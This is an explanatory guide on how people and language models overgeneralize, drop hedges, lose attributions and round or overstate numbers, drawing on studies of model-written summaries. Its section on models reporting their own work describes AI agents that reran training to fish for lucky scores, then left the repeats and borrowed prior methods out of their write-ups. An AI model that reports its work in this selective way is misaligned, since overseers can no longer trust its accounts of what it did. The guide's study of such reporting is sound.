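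Vagueness can also hide unpleasant facts. *Do LLMs Rewrite History?* (2026) covers 500 contested events from 45 countries, each with a factual account and a revisionist one. Under neutral prompts, the models' rates of revisionism ranged from 10.6% to 31.6%. Their most common fault was to soften or omit the worst facts while keeping a confident, fluent style. Replacing "the army massacred the villagers" with "the events remain complex" does not correct an overgeneralization, and an editor should restore the statement about the massacre.

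### "First", "only", "always" and "never"

"Ravens are black" is still true if one raven is white, but a single counterexample makes a claim with "first", "only", "always" or "never" false. These words need a separate check, and some of the usual repairs don't work on them. For example, a writer can weaken "all" to "most" but can't change "first" to "mostly first".

"New Zealand was the first country to give women the vote" refers to a law of 1893. But the Wyoming Territory had given women the vote in 1869, and the Isle of Man gave it to some women who owned property in 1881. Writers usually fix the claim by narrowing it to say that New Zealand was the first self-governing country to let women vote in national elections on the same terms as men. "Self-governing country" rules out Wyoming, and "on the same terms as men" rules out the Isle of Man.

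If a claim that something was first needs four or five qualifications to be true, the record probably isn't worth mentioning. The writer can instead say that New Zealand gave women the vote in 1893, a quarter of a century before Britain let any women vote in parliamentary elections. This is just as impressive, and it stays true even if some small island gave women the vote earlier. Where the evidence is incomplete, as in archaeology, "the earliest known" is better than "the first", because someone may dig up an older example.

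"Only" is safest when there is a complete list to check. Jeannette Rankin cast the only vote in Congress against declaring war on Japan in 1941, as the roll call shows. But nobody has a list of all the women who ran printing shops in the seventeenth century, so a model's claim that one of them was "the only woman printer of her time" would be a guess.

An "always" claim often has one well-known exception, and naming it is usually enough to correct the claim. For example, "England has always been a monarchy" can become "England has been a monarchy since the tenth century, except between 1649 and 1660."

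Writers who use "never" often confuse a rule with what people did. The claim that women never voted in British parliamentary elections before 1918 is false, because Lily Maxwell, a Manchester shopkeeper, voted in a by-election in 1867 after a clerk put her on the register by mistake. The law of 1832 had given the new voting rights to "male persons", so a writer who means the rule can say that the law excluded women, which Maxwell's vote doesn't contradict.

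### How people and models interpret generics

Writers often know the limits of a generalization and assume that readers will supply them. Peters, Bertazzoli and colleagues (2026), in *Generics in science communication*, tested that assumption with findings from psychology and medicine. They surveyed 192 laypeople, who had at most an undergraduate degree, and 240 experts with graduate or professional degrees, mostly in psychology or biomedicine. They also collected 50 sets of responses each from ChatGPT-5 and DeepSeek-V3.1, two models from 2025.

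Each participant rated 18 one-sentence conclusions. Six were generics such as "statins reduce the risk of major adverse cardiovascular events", six were in the past tense, and six had a hedge ("might" or "the study suggests that"). The researchers rotated the wording so that every conclusion appeared in all three forms across the survey. Participants used five-point scales to rate how credible each conclusion was and how widely it applied, from "only to the people studied" to "all people".

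Compared with laypeople, specialists interpreted the generics more narrowly and the models interpreted them more broadly. The table shows how far each group's ratings of the generics differed from laypeople's.

| Group | How widely it applies | How credible it is |
|---|---|---|
| Psychologists | −0.32 | −0.22 |
| Biomedical researchers | −0.48 | −0.24 |
| ChatGPT-5 | +0.25 | +1.05 |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | +0.53 | +0.69 |

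Experts from other fields did not differ significantly from laypeople, which suggests that knowing the subject matters more than having an advanced degree. The same may be true of history. A historian who writes "Victorians disapproved of divorce" may be thinking of particular classes and decades, but a reader without that background can't tell which ones from the word "Victorians".

Across all participants, putting a finding in the past tense lowered the rating of how widely it applied by 0.36 points compared with the generic, and made it very slightly more credible. This helps when reporting a trial, but not when writing history, where nearly every sentence is already in the past tense. "Spartans began training at seven" is as sweeping as a claim about the present, so the writer has to state the limits explicitly.

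Peters and colleagues also asked which wording would best report a statistically significant finding with a medium effect. Of the human participants, 64% chose "this study suggests" and only 6% chose the bare generic. ChatGPT-5 chose the generic 52% of the time, often on the grounds that it was direct and easy for non-experts to use. DeepSeek chose "this study suggests" 56% of the time, which was closer to the human participants.

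The researchers acknowledge that someone who gives a sentence a high score may be describing how broad it sounds without believing that the finding applies to everyone. The models' scores also don't show what the models would write unprompted, but Fomsgaard and colleagues (2026) found that model-written texts were more generic than human ones. Together, the two results are a reason not to rely on a model's own judgment that a generalization is narrow enough.

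### When to keep the generic

Bowker argues against the advice to replace every generic with a quantity. Generics are easy to understand, and children use them before they master "all" and "some". They can also express a real regularity. "People with disease X develop disease Y" suggests a connection between the diseases, whereas "most people with disease X develop disease Y" could be true just because nearly everyone gets disease Y.

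Adding a quantity such as "most" to a historical claim can also hide the reason for it. "Most women in England before 1920 did not have an Oxford degree" is true, but the same was true of most men. From "Oxford did not give degrees to women before 1920", the reader learns that there was a rule.

Generics about living groups carry an extra risk because readers may think the pattern is part of the group's nature. Bowker cites the philosopher Sally Haslanger's example "women are submissive", which can suggest that women are submissive by nature. "Women are oppressed" is also a generic, but it doesn't invite that conclusion. If the cause is a law or an employer's policy, it is often best to name it. For example, "the bank did not promote women" is better than "women did not become managers".

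A generic fails when someone uses it to answer a different question from the one it was meant to answer. In April 2020, Daniel Koch of the Swiss Federal Office for Public Health told a press conference that "children are not infectious" to explain why grandparents could hug their grandchildren. Some news outlets took this to mean that children could not pass on the coronavirus, and others that they rarely did. Bowker argues that the difference hardly mattered for the original question, because hugging would be acceptable on either reading.

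But people later quoted Koch in debates about reopening schools. If children can never spread the virus, there is no reason to keep schools closed to stop them spreading it. But if they spread it only rarely, thousands of them mixing every day could still cause too many infections. Bowker's replacement, "children with COVID-19 pose a low risk to their grandparents", is still a generic but is much harder to apply to schools.

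A chatbot's generalization may suit the original question but mislead when the user copies it into an essay or asks a follow-up. "Married women could not own property" is a reasonable answer to someone wondering why the husband in a Victorian novel controls his wife's money, but it misleads someone researching a particular family's estate, because the wife may have had property held in trust. When the question changes, a model should recheck its earlier generalization before building on it.

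### Caricatures of past societies

Some evidence suggests that models exaggerate what was distinctive about the past. *Chronologic* (Underwood, Qiu and colleagues, 2026) presents a benchmark of 866 questions from 187 English-language texts published between 1831 and 1930. In the hardest tasks, a model must write something that could have appeared in a particular setting, such as a reply from a theosophical magazine in 1903 or a line of dialogue for a character in a novel. Another model compares the result with authentic passages and plausible wrong answers.

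The researchers set the scale so that an authentic passage scores 90 on average. On these writing tasks, GPT-5.6 scored highest at 71.7, followed by GPT-6 Astra at 71.4. GPT-4o, from 2024, scored 26.0. Factual knowledge is no longer the main obstacle, since GPT-6 Astra scored 96.1 on the knowledge questions. It could also match the style of a given year closely. The models' passages still differed from authentic ones because they tended to "overplay and caricature" whatever differs most from modern norms. Characters in nineteenth-century novels said "thee" and "thou" where nobody would have, and women were exaggeratedly pious.

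This resembles scope inflation, since the models give some people's habits to characters who would not have had them. But the researchers noticed the pattern by reading the answers and did not count how often it occurred. Writing dialogue is also different from making a claim, so a model that makes an aunt too pious might still answer correctly if asked how religious Victorian women were.

A user will probably get a less stereotyped answer by asking about Methodist shopkeepers in Leeds in the 1870s than by asking what "the Victorians" thought. In one experiment that supports this, GPT-5.4's score on the writing tasks fell from 68.0 to 54.3 when the researchers gave it the right questions with the wrong settings, so the model was using the details. Asking the model to criticize its draft may help too. Reasoning models chose the authentic answer over their own weak one in 71% to 84% of comparisons,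 although a user will rarely have an authentic answer to compare with the draft.

Direct measurements of how often models overgeneralize about history are scarce, and most history benchmarks test something else. For example, Gao, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Can LLMs Act as Historians?*, tested reasoning from evidence and found that 18 models struggled with complex research questions about China's imperial examinations. Hutchinson (2026), in *Benchmarking as Source Criticism*, compared five benchmarks and found that performance dropped sharply from multiple-choice to open-ended questions. Multiple-choice tests are a poor guide to overgeneralization because the model doesn't write its own claims.

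The nearest evidence comes from Poland's school-leaving exam in history. *Lost in Historical Time?* (Trzoss, Dudzic and colleagues, 2026) tested eight leading models on the exams from 2023 to 2025, and they scored close to the maximum. The models repeatedly reasoned from what a source said when they should have analyzed the source itself, and they repeatedly placed answers in the wrong historical period. Attributing a view and limiting the period would correct these mistakes, but the researchers identified them by reading the answers, so they don't report how often the models overgeneralized.

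A direct test would need a record of which claims hold for which societies and when. The Seshat databank is one such record. It has 36,000 data points on more than 600 past societies, and distinguishes direct evidence from inference. Hauser, Kondor and colleagues (2024) turned it into multiple-choice questions in *Large Language Models' Expert-level Global History Knowledge Benchmark*. The best of the seven models they tested, GPT-4 Turbo, scored 46%, compared with 25% for guessing. Researchers could use the same records to check open-ended answers. If a model wrote that ancient empires had professional armies, they could count the empires for which that was true.

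## Restating a source without strengthening it

Someone checking a summary or paraphrase can compare it with the source, without first finding a record, as they would have to for a claim about ancient empires. They only have to decide whether the restatement claims more than the source does.

### Six comparisons

For each claim in the restatement, find the sentence in the source that it came from. Then compare the two on one feature at a time:

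1. Population: does the claim cover people, places or things that the researchers didn't study?
2. Tense: has "this happened" become "this happens"?
3. Quantity: have any shares, doses or time limits gone missing?
4. Certainty: is every "may" and "suggests" still there, and still attached to the same claim?
5. Causal wording: has an association turned into an effect?
6. Attribution: can the reader still tell whose claim it is?

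Here is an invented abstract to try this on:

> We surveyed 312 retired teachers in two Danish towns. Of the 140 who gardened every week, 31% slept badly, compared with 42% of the other 172. The association remained after we adjusted for age, and it may reflect the extra time gardeners spent outdoors. Most of the gardeners told us the work calmed them.

And here is a careless summary: "Gardening calms older adults and improves their sleep by getting them outdoors."

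| Feature | Abstract | Summary |
|---|---|---|
| Population | Retired teachers in two Danish towns | Older adults |
| Tense | "slept badly" | "improves their sleep" |
| Quantity | 31% compared with 42%; "most of the gardeners" | None |
| Certainty | Time outdoors "may" explain the association | Time outdoors explains it |
| Causal wording | "association" | "improves" |
| Attribution | The gardeners said that the work calmed them | "Gardening calms" |

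The summary fails all six comparisons. Making each comparison separately helps because an edit that fixes one problem often leaves another. "Gardening improved sleep among retired teachers in Denmark" has the right population and tense but still presents gardening as the cause. "Gardening may improve sleep in older adults" is hedged but extends the claim well beyond the people surveyed.

A restatement can also put a hedge on the wrong claim. "Weekly gardeners may have slept badly less often" makes a plain count sound uncertain, but in the abstract "may" applies to the explanation. Understating a source misleads readers too, so the checker should look for claims that have become weaker as well as stronger.

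A faithful version is "In a survey of 312 retired teachers in Denmark, 31% of weekly gardeners slept badly, compared with 42% of the others." This is nine words longer than the careless version and omits the time outdoors and the calming effect. A writer who is short of space should cut a whole claim rather than keep it without its hedge.

### Broader conclusions in research summaries

Peters and Chin-Yee made comparisons like these on 4,900 summaries by ten models. The models summarized 200 abstracts, half from leading medical journals and half from multidisciplinary science journals, and 100 full medical articles. Four of the models were in wide use when the study began in January 2024, and the other six come from the second round of testing in March 2025.

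Two coders marked a text as having a broad conclusion if it stated any result as a generic, in the present tense or as a recommendation for action. A third coder, who did not know where the summaries came from, coded 100 of the texts and mostly agreed with the first two. A recommendation the model added has no matching sentence in the source, so it fails before the six comparisons begin.

The table shows what percentage of the summaries of the 100 medical abstracts had a broad conclusion. Of the abstracts themselves, 20% had one. A dash means the researchers did not try that prompt.

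| Model | Plain request | Asked to work step by step | Asked to avoid inaccuracies |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 34 | 37 | 46 |
| GPT-4 Turbo | 50 | 50 | 56 |
| Llama 2 70B | 51 | – | – |
| Claude 2 | 19 | – | – |
| ChatGPT-4o | 65 | 75 | 80 |
| ChatGPT-4.5 | 41 | – | – |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 89 | 76 | 93 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 31 | 39 | 24 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 40 | – | – |
| DeepSeek | 46 | 68 | 87 |

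Peters and Chin-Yee subtracted the 20% from each figure to get a rate of overgeneralization, which is 69% for Llama 3.3 on a plain request. This is a net rate, since Llama 3.3 broadened 71 of the abstracts and narrowed two. Across the models, the most common change was from a quantified claim to a generic one.

Newer models tended to do worse, although ChatGPT-4.5 did better than GPT-4 Turbo. The Claude models' summaries did not differ significantly from the abstracts. This does not show that they were faithful, because Claude 3.7's rate of 40% is twice the rate in the originals.

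A prompt that included the words "do not introduce any inaccuracies" nearly doubled the odds of a broad conclusion compared with a plain request (an odds ratio of 1.90). Only Claude 3.5 improved. Peters and Chin-Yee tentatively compare the effect to how trying not to think of a pink elephant brings one to mind. Another possible explanation is that the prompt produced longer summaries. One broad statement was enough to mark a whole summary as broad, so longer summaries could raise the count without any sentence getting worse.

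Experts had already summarized the full articles for *NEJM Journal Watch*, a digest for doctors, so the researchers could compare the models' summaries with theirs. The experts' summaries did not differ significantly from the articles in how often they drew broad conclusions. Summaries by GPT-4 Turbo, ChatGPT-4o and DeepSeek were much more likely to contain broad conclusions than the experts' summaries (odds ratio 4.85, 95% confidence interval 3.06 to 7.70). These experts were writing for other experts. University press offices might have done less well in the comparison, because they have reasons to hype their research.

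Peters and Chin-Yee describe this result as "nearly five times more likely", which is an almost-true claim. Odds are the chance that something happens divided by the chance that it doesn't, so a ratio of odds exaggerates the difference when the outcome is common. If 30% of the expert summaries had broad conclusions, odds 4.85 times as high would mean that about 68% of the models' summaries did, a little over twice as many. The problem is plainer with Llama 3.3, which they describe as 39 times more likely than the abstracts to have a broad conclusion. 20% of the abstracts had one, and 39 times that would be 780%.

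The examples vary in seriousness. One trial found that a weekly dose of dulaglutide, a diabetes drug, controlled blood sugar in young people better than a placebo over 26 weeks. Llama 3.3 called the drug "an effective and safe treatment option". This left out the dose, the time limit and the placebo, and added a claim of safety that was not in the abstract's conclusion. In another study, researchers reported an association between healthy habits and a lower risk of diabetes among women who had had diabetes in pregnancy. ChatGPT-4o wrote that each healthy choice "significantly lowers the risk". Peters and Chin-Yee list this as a change of tense, but it also turns an association into a causal claim, which matters more to a woman deciding what to do.

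### When a broader summary is fair

In *AI Overgeneralizes Science*, Grawitch objects that many of these changes may be reasonable inferences. Abstracts are the most cautious part of a scientific paper, and researchers routinely generalize much further in their discussion sections. Readers also expect a summary to help them make sense of a finding. On this view, the study measured how closely the models kept to the text, so it cannot distinguish exaggeration from ordinary scientific inference.

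Peters and Chin-Yee concede that broad claims can be warranted, but they did not assess whether the ones they studied were. They judged summaries by their fidelity to the original text, arguing that if a user asks only for a summary, any departure from the text's scope is a fault in the output.

The study's own data partly support Grawitch. Of the 200 abstracts, 108 already had a broad conclusion: 88 of the 100 from multidisciplinary journals, but only 20 of the medical ones. Writing results in the present tense is normal in some fields and unusual in others. When DeepSeek changed "was associated with" to "is associated with" in a sentence about weight-loss surgery and cancer, it followed a common convention and probably misled few readers.

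But readers of a summary can't tell who made the inference. If the abstract is about retired teachers and the summary is about older adults, they will assume the researchers drew the wider conclusion and had grounds for it. A model can avoid this by reporting the finding as it stands and then adding the inference as its own, for example "The survey covered only retired teachers, but other retired people may well show the same pattern." This gives readers the help with interpretation that Grawitch thinks they want, and the summary stays faithful to the source.

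The results are also old for the field. Grawitch tried the same three prompts on Peters and Chin-Yee's own article with two later models, ChatGPT 5.2 Instant and Claude Sonnet 4.5, and the overgeneralizations did not reliably appear. Grawitch calls the test anecdotal, and a single article can't show that the problem is gone. It might persist partly because the models read generics broadly, which Peters and colleagues think may lead the models to widen a source's conclusions.

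### How "may" becomes "is"

Belem and colleagues studied only changes in certainty. They asked five models to paraphrase 397 findings from scientific papers or rewrite them as a *New York Times* journalist would, and to paraphrase or simplify 800 sentences from radiology reports. The language model described earlier then compared each rewrite with its original. The table shows the percentage of rewrites it rated as more certain or less certain than the original.

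| Model | Science, paraphrase | Science, news | Radiology, paraphrase | Radiology, simplified |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 nano | 37.5 | 44.3 | 25.8 | 12.5 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 48.1 | 74.8 | 29.1 | 20.1 |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 60.2 | 75.3 | 24.3 | 26.8 |
| Qwen3 8B | 43.1 | 57.7 | 31.1 | 18.2 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 64.0 | 69.3 | 38.3 | 26.0 |

News rewriting changed certainty most often. For one paper's claim that growth factors can make wounds regenerate, Claude Haiku changed "these studies provide evidence that" to "Scientists have discovered", while GPT-5.4 nano kept the original wording almost unchanged. Imitating journalists explains only some of these changes. The same judge detected a change in 23.9% of news articles that people had written about the same findings, though this comparison is rough because the journalists had more context and different instructions.

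Most of the models raised certainty 1.5 to 2 times as often as they lowered it. The main exception was Llama 3.3, which raised and lowered certainty about equally often in science and mostly lowered it in radiology. A heavily hedged sentence has more room to become certain than to become doubtful, which could produce this tilt by itself, so Belem and colleagues compared equal numbers of the most and least certain scientific findings. Every model except GPT-5.4 nano strengthened 50% to 75% of the least certain findings, but the models weakened only 20% to 50% of the most certain ones.

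Shortening a text also tends to remove its hedges, and shorter rewrites did raise certainty more. But shortening explains only part of the increase, because several models still raised certainty in roughly half of the news rewrites that were within one word of the original length.

The highest rates in the table are less alarming than they look because they include slight differences. Counting only clear differences lowers the rates for news rewriting to between 4.3% and 15.6%, though four of the five models still strengthened claims more often than they weakened them. The judge also makes mistakes. The researchers tested an early version of it on 100 scientific findings, each paired with a model-written variant meant to be equally certain, and it found a difference in 13 of the pairs.

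Larger models from early 2026 still often changed the certainty of the original when rewriting news. Claude Opus 4.7 did so in 55.7% of cases, Gemini 3.5 Flash in 69.5%, and GPT-5.4 in 46.1%. About two thirds of GPT-5.4's changes made the text less certain, so not every model tends to inflate certainty.

Belem and colleagues then had each model paraphrase its own output, up to five times. Most of the change in the scientific findings came in the first round, but the radiology sentences kept becoming more certain. Claude Haiku had made 20% of them more certain after one paraphrase and 40% after five, while the share that had become less certain stayed roughly flat. The radiology sentences had about three times as many hedges per hundred words, which may have given the models more to remove.

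In one series of rewrites, "there could be tiny pleural effusions" (fluid around the lungs) became "may be present" and then "are present". An editor comparing "could be" with "may be" would have seen no problem. Anyone revising text in several rounds should therefore compare each draft with the original source, because comparing it only with the previous draft can miss a gradual change.

Prompting partly helped models preserve certainty. The researchers told the models to preserve the meaning, not to hallucinate, and to preserve "the degree of certainty in the original text". With all three instructions, the share of scientific paraphrases with altered certainty fell from 50.6% to 40.1%, and the share of news rewrites from 64.3% to 41.9%. Only the instruction about certainty removed most of the bias towards overstating it. The models then overstated and understated certainty about equally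 often, which is better on average but doesn't help someone relying on one particular sentence.

This is a better result than Peters and Chin-Yee got by asking for accuracy. The studies measured different faults, so we can't tell from them which instructions work best, but it seems sensible to name the feature the model should preserve. Belem and colleagues also suggest comparing each rewrite with its source and rejecting any that change its certainty. A user can do something similar by asking the model to put each claim in its draft beside the matching source sentence and go through the six comparisons, although neither study tested this.

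### Why temperature had opposite effects

The two studies appear to disagree about randomness. A language model writes by giving each possible next word a probability and then choosing one. A setting called temperature controls how much chance enters the choice. If word *i* has probability *p*ᵢ at temperature 1, then at temperature *T* the model chooses it with probability

*p*ᵢ^(1/*T*) / Σ *p*ⱼ^(1/*T*)

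where the sum runs over all the possible words. As *T* approaches 0, the most probable word gets nearly all of the probability. Always choosing that word is known as greedy decoding, or temperature 0.

Peters and Chin-Yee found that the odds of a broad conclusion were 76% lower at temperature 0 than at 0.7, and they recommend the lower setting for high-stakes summaries. Belem and colleagues compared greedy decoding with sampling at temperature 1, with the least likely words excluded. They found that greedy decoding increased certainty distortion by 9% to 20%, mostly by making text more certain.

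Both results can be right because a claim's scope and certainty can change independently. Suppose a source reads "the drug may have reduced pain in the 40 patients". The paraphrase "the drug reduced pain in the 40 patients" keeps the scope but drops the hedge, while "the drug may reduce pain" keeps the hedge but extends the claim beyond those patients. A setting can therefore reduce one fault while increasing the other.

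The formula suggests how this might happen. Lowering the temperature makes a model use its most probable wording more often, whether or not that wording is faithful to the source. Suppose a model summarizing a medical abstract gives "reduced" a probability of 60% and "reduces" 40%. It will use the past tense 60% of the time at temperature 1, 64% at 0.7 and 100% at 0 (greedy decoding), so lowering the temperature to 0 eliminates the unwanted present tense. Now suppose the same model, rewriting a finding as news, gives "causes" 60% and "may cause" 40%. The hedge survives in four rewrites out of ten at temperature 1 and in none at temperature 0.

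Neither team tested this explanation, and other differences between the studies could account for the results. Peters and Chin-Yee used whole abstracts and mostly older models, while Belem and colleagues used single sentences. Either way, temperature 0 is not a general fix for overstatement, and anyone who uses it to control scope should still check the hedges.

### Losing track of who said it

Dropping an attribution can make a true sentence false. "The senator said that the app was harming teenagers" is true if the senator said so, but "The app is harming teenagers" is true only if the senator was right.

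Hagar, Agustianto and Diakopoulos (2025), in *Not Wrong, But Untrue*, found this error when they tested tools that journalists might use to search documents. They collected 300 news articles, legal documents and academic papers about attempts to ban TikTok in the United States. They asked ChatGPT, Gemini 2.5 Pro and NotebookLM (a Google tool that cites passages from the user's documents) five questions, ranging from broad to very specific. Of the 40 responses, 12 contained at least one unsupported statement. The rate was 40% for ChatGPT and Gemini and 13% for NotebookLM.

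The tools seldom invented names or numbers. More often, they turned a senator's opinion at a hearing into a fact about the dangers of TikTok, or presented the worries of someone quoted in a news story as their own conclusions. Sometimes they added "is seen as", which sounds like an attribution but doesn't identify whose view it is. They also made confident claims about the documents that nothing in the text supported, such as that an article was for a general audience.

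The percentages are only a rough guide, because one researcher annotated all the responses and the responses covered a single topic. NotebookLM's lower rate may come from its citations, but the tools also differed in how they handled the documents. The kinds of error are more informative than the percentages. Hagar and colleagues advise journalists to ask who made each claim, and whether the document argues for it or only mentions the subject. A citation makes those questions quicker to answer, but someone still has to judge whether the passage supports the claim.

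In a summary with several speakers, it is safest to repeat the name whenever the speaker changes. In "The senator said the app was harming teenagers. It also sends data abroad," the reader can't tell whether the second sentence is the senator's claim or the model's.

### When models report their own work

AI agents increasingly run experiments and then write them up. The source is then the agent's own record of what it did, which readers of the write-up may never see. *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) describes a test by the research group Epoch AI in which this led to serious overstatement.

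Epoch AI gave the models Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol 3,000 GPU hours each to invent a new way of training language models. It compared their methods with a recent one by human researchers that neither model had seen. After an adjustment for slower training, GPT-5.6 Sol's method achieved 15% of the human method's gain, and Fable 5's did not improve performance.

Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol both reported better results than their methods justified. They repeated nearly identical training runs, which made a good score more likely to occur by chance. If scores vary randomly with a standard deviation of one point, the best of ten identical runs will be about 1.5 points above the average, even if the method has no effect. In its working notes, Fable 5 described its repeats as "purely to fish for better checkpoints" (saved versions of the trained model). Its write-up mentioned them only briefly and only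 for some of the measurements, and GPT-5.6 Sol's write-up omitted them.

The write-ups also described the new methods in detail, even though those methods did little, while barely acknowledging the earlier work behind them. Owen and Bye say the write-ups "weren't directly untrue". A checker who compared each sentence with the record might have passed most of them, because the problem was what the write-ups left out.

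Newer models did much the same. GPT-6 Astra, whose training data probably included the human method, got the highest score by partly rebuilding it. Its write-up did not mention the method, even though the model had searched the code for it by name. A better score therefore doesn't guarantee a more candid report, but this was one task and a handful of models, so it can't show how often agents overstate their results.

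For a write-up of an agent's experiments, the comparison also has to start from the source. Before reading the write-up, a checker can list the facts in the record that would change a reader's opinion of the result, such as how many runs the agent made, whether the method it was trying to beat got as many, and which earlier work it used. Any that the write-up omits should be added next to the result.

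## Rounding and reporting numbers

An agent that made ten training runs can report that number exactly. Many other numbers are harder, because the model knows them only roughly or has more digits than the reader can use. The writer then has five choices to make, in this order:

1. What is the number for?
2. How accurately does the writer know it?
3. How many digits should it keep?
4. Does it need "about", a range, or a bound such as "at least"?
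5. Does it need a date or a source?

Suppose a town festival sold 12,847 tickets. Children under five got in free, and the organizers think between 1,000 and 2,000 of them came. A newspaper reader who asks about attendance wants a rough idea of the festival's size. The festival's accountant needs the exact number of tickets sold, and a fire officer needs to know whether the crowd stayed below a legal limit of 15,000.

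Suppose an event counted 12,847 tickets and also admitted an estimated 1,000 to 2,000 children without tickets. The ticket count is exact, but total attendance could be anywhere from 13,847 to 14,847. Adding the midpoint of 1,500 children gives 14,347, but the estimate doesn't support the last three digits. A writer should keep as many digits as the purpose needs or the evidence supports, whichever is fewer, so a newspaper would get "about 14,000" and an accountant would get "12,847 tickets".

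The fire officer needs an upper bound, "fewer than 15,000". An upper bound on what happened should be rounded up, since "at most 14,800" would be false if all 2,000 children came. A lower bound should be rounded down. Limits on what people may do should be rounded in the opposite direction, so a maximum is rounded down. If a bridge can bear 7.6 tonnes, the posted limit should be 7 tonnes, even though 8 is nearer.

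A figure needs a date if the rounded number will soon be wrong. The world's population is growing by about 70 million a year, so "8.3 billion" will be out of date within a year or two, while "8 billion" should stay correct until nearly 2030. A figure needs a source if good authorities disagree about the digits shown. China and Nepal announced in 2020 that Everest is 8,849 metres high, but an American team measured 8,850 in 1999. "About 8,850 metres" is compatible with both, so it doesn't need a source.

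### How far rounding can move a number

Rounding to *k* significant figures can change a number by up to 5 × 10^−*k* of its value. If the number is *m* × 10^*e*, with *m* at least 1 and less than 10, the values it can round to are 10^(*e*−*k*+1) apart. Rounding moves it by at most half that gap, or 5 × 10^(*e*−*k*), which is a relative change of at most (5 × 10^−*k*) / *m*. This limit is largest when *m* is close to 1.

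| Figures kept | Limit | A number starting with 1 | A number starting with 9 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | 14,900 → 10,000 (33%) | 94,900 → 90,000 (5%) |
| 2 | 5% | 10,490 → 10,000 (4.7%) | 94,490 → 94,000 (0.5%) |
| 3 | 0.5% | 10,049 → 10,000 (0.5%) | 94,449 → 94,400 (0.05%) |

Rounding to two significant figures changes a number by at most about 5%, so two figures are enough when an error of that size wouldn't matter to the reader. The relative error can be largest for numbers that start with 1, so they often need a third figure.

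Errors also build up when a writer calculates with rounded numbers. If a price and a quantity are each 5% too high, their product is about 10% too high. The sum of 1.4 and 1.4 is 2.8, which rounds to 3, but rounding each number first gives 1 + 1 = 2. It is best to calculate with all the available digits and round only the result.

### When rounding changes the claim

A small change to a number can make a sentence false if it crosses an important threshold. Suppose 48.6% of the households in a town own a dog. "About half" moves the figure by 1.4 percentage points, which is usually harmless. But "a majority of households own a dog" is false, because a majority means more than half. "Nearly half" is better than either because it shows that the figure is below half and is just as short as "about half".

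If 48.6% of members voted for a merger, "about half" is a poor report because it leaves out that the merger failed. In Germany's 2025 federal election, the party BSW received 4.98% of the vote in the official count. That rounds to 5%, the usual threshold for entering parliament, but the party won no seats. Graders often allow numerical answers a fixed tolerance of a few percent, which would miss such errors. The writer has to check whether rounding moves a figure onto or across a threshold.

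Rounding can distort comparisons even more than single figures. If a museum had 1.4 million visitors one year and 1.6 million the next, attendance rose by 14%. Rounded to the nearest million, the figures become 1 million and 2 million, and attendance seems to have doubled. Rounding can also hide a rise of 50%, from 1.6 million to 2.4 million, because both figures round to 2 million.

Rounding can move each figure by up to half the rounding step, so it can change the difference between two figures by up to a whole step. Here the figures are rounded to the nearest million, but the true difference is only 200,000. To keep the error in that difference to a tenth or less, they would have to be rounded to the nearest 20,000 or finer.

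Rounding also limits what a model can work out from someone else's figures. If 1.4 million means anything from 1.35 to 1.45 million, and 1.6 million means anything from 1.55 to 1.65 million, a rise from the first to the second could be as small as 7% or as large as 22%. A model that has the full counts should calculate the percentage from them. If it has only the rounded ones, "rose from about 1.4 million to about 1.6 million" is safer than "rose by 14.3%".

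### False precision

Unlike rounding, which drops known digits, false precision adds digits that the writer has no grounds for. For example, a model may write that a library holds 41,300 books when it has grounds only for "about 40,000". The invented digits do more harm than a rounding error of the same size because they lead readers to think someone counted the books.

*Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025) reports that DeepSeek-V3, a leading open model at the time, was asked for a person's birthday and told to answer only if it knew. In three attempts it gave three different wrong dates, "03-07", "15-06" and "01-01". Any one of them would have seemed like something the model had looked up.

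A simple way to check how precisely a model should state a number is to ask it the same question several times in separate conversations. If it puts a library's collection at 41,300, then 38,900, then 43,750, it can justify nothing more precise than "about 40,000." Even if the answers agree, the figure could be wrong, because a model can repeat the same mistake.

Unit conversion is another common cause of false precision. A walk of "about 3 miles" becomes "4.83 kilometres", although the speaker might have called anything from two and a half to three and a half miles "about 3". The conversion should keep roughly the precision of the original, as in "about 5 kilometres". The familiar figure of 98.6°F for normal body temperature is a conversion of 37°C, and healthy people's temperatures vary by far more than a tenth of a degree.

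Sometimes an exact figure happens to be round. According to a well-known story, the surveyors who first measured Everest got exactly 29,000 feet, and published 29,002 so that nobody would think they had guessed. The honest solution is to state the precision in words, such as "29,000 feet, to the nearest foot".

Writers also have a social incentive to sound precise. *Social Meaning in Large Language Models* (Mühlenbernd, 2026) describes an experiment in which 371 people judged speakers who gave either a plain figure or an approximate one. In one scenario, the speaker told either an insurance agent or a friend considering buying a bicycle that one cost "$500" or "about $500". People rated speakers who left out "about" as more competent, knowledgeable and helpful, but also more pedantic. The competence advantage was larger where precision mattered, as with the insurance claim. A model that drops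 "about" may therefore seem more credible without being any more accurate, especially where a wrong figure would do the most damage.

Rounding can also make an answer too vague. *Answer Only as Precisely as Justified* (2026) proposes that a system should word each claim as precisely as the evidence supports. It also warns that weak systems could use vagueness to look trustworthy. Saying that the library has "between a hundred and a million books" would almost never be wrong, but readers would learn almost nothing from it.

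### What "around" tells a reader

A writer who doesn't know the exact number can give a range or say "around". A range has clear limits, but *On the Optimality of Vagueness* (Égré, Spector and colleagues, 2020) argues that "around" can be better than any exact interval at conveying what the speaker knows.

Suppose someone who went to a party is sure there were between 40 and 100 guests. Their best guess is 70, and they think there is an 80% chance that the number was between 60 and 80. "Between 40 and 100" is certain to be true but leaves out the best guess. "Between 60 and 80" is more informative but has a one in five chance of being false. "I am 80% confident that there were between 60 and 80" is accurate but clumsy. "Around 70" gives the best guess without ruling out 85.

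The argument depends on how a listener interprets "around". On their account, "around 40" means that the number lies within some distance *y* of 40, but the speaker doesn't specify *y*. The listener has to consider every possible distance. A number close to 40 is within most of them, while a distant number is only within the largest, so the listener concludes that close numbers are more likely. In symbols, the probability that the number is *k*, after hearing "around *n*", is proportional to

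P(*k*) × P(*y* ≥ |*n* − *k*|)

where P(*k*) is how likely the listener thought *k* was beforehand.

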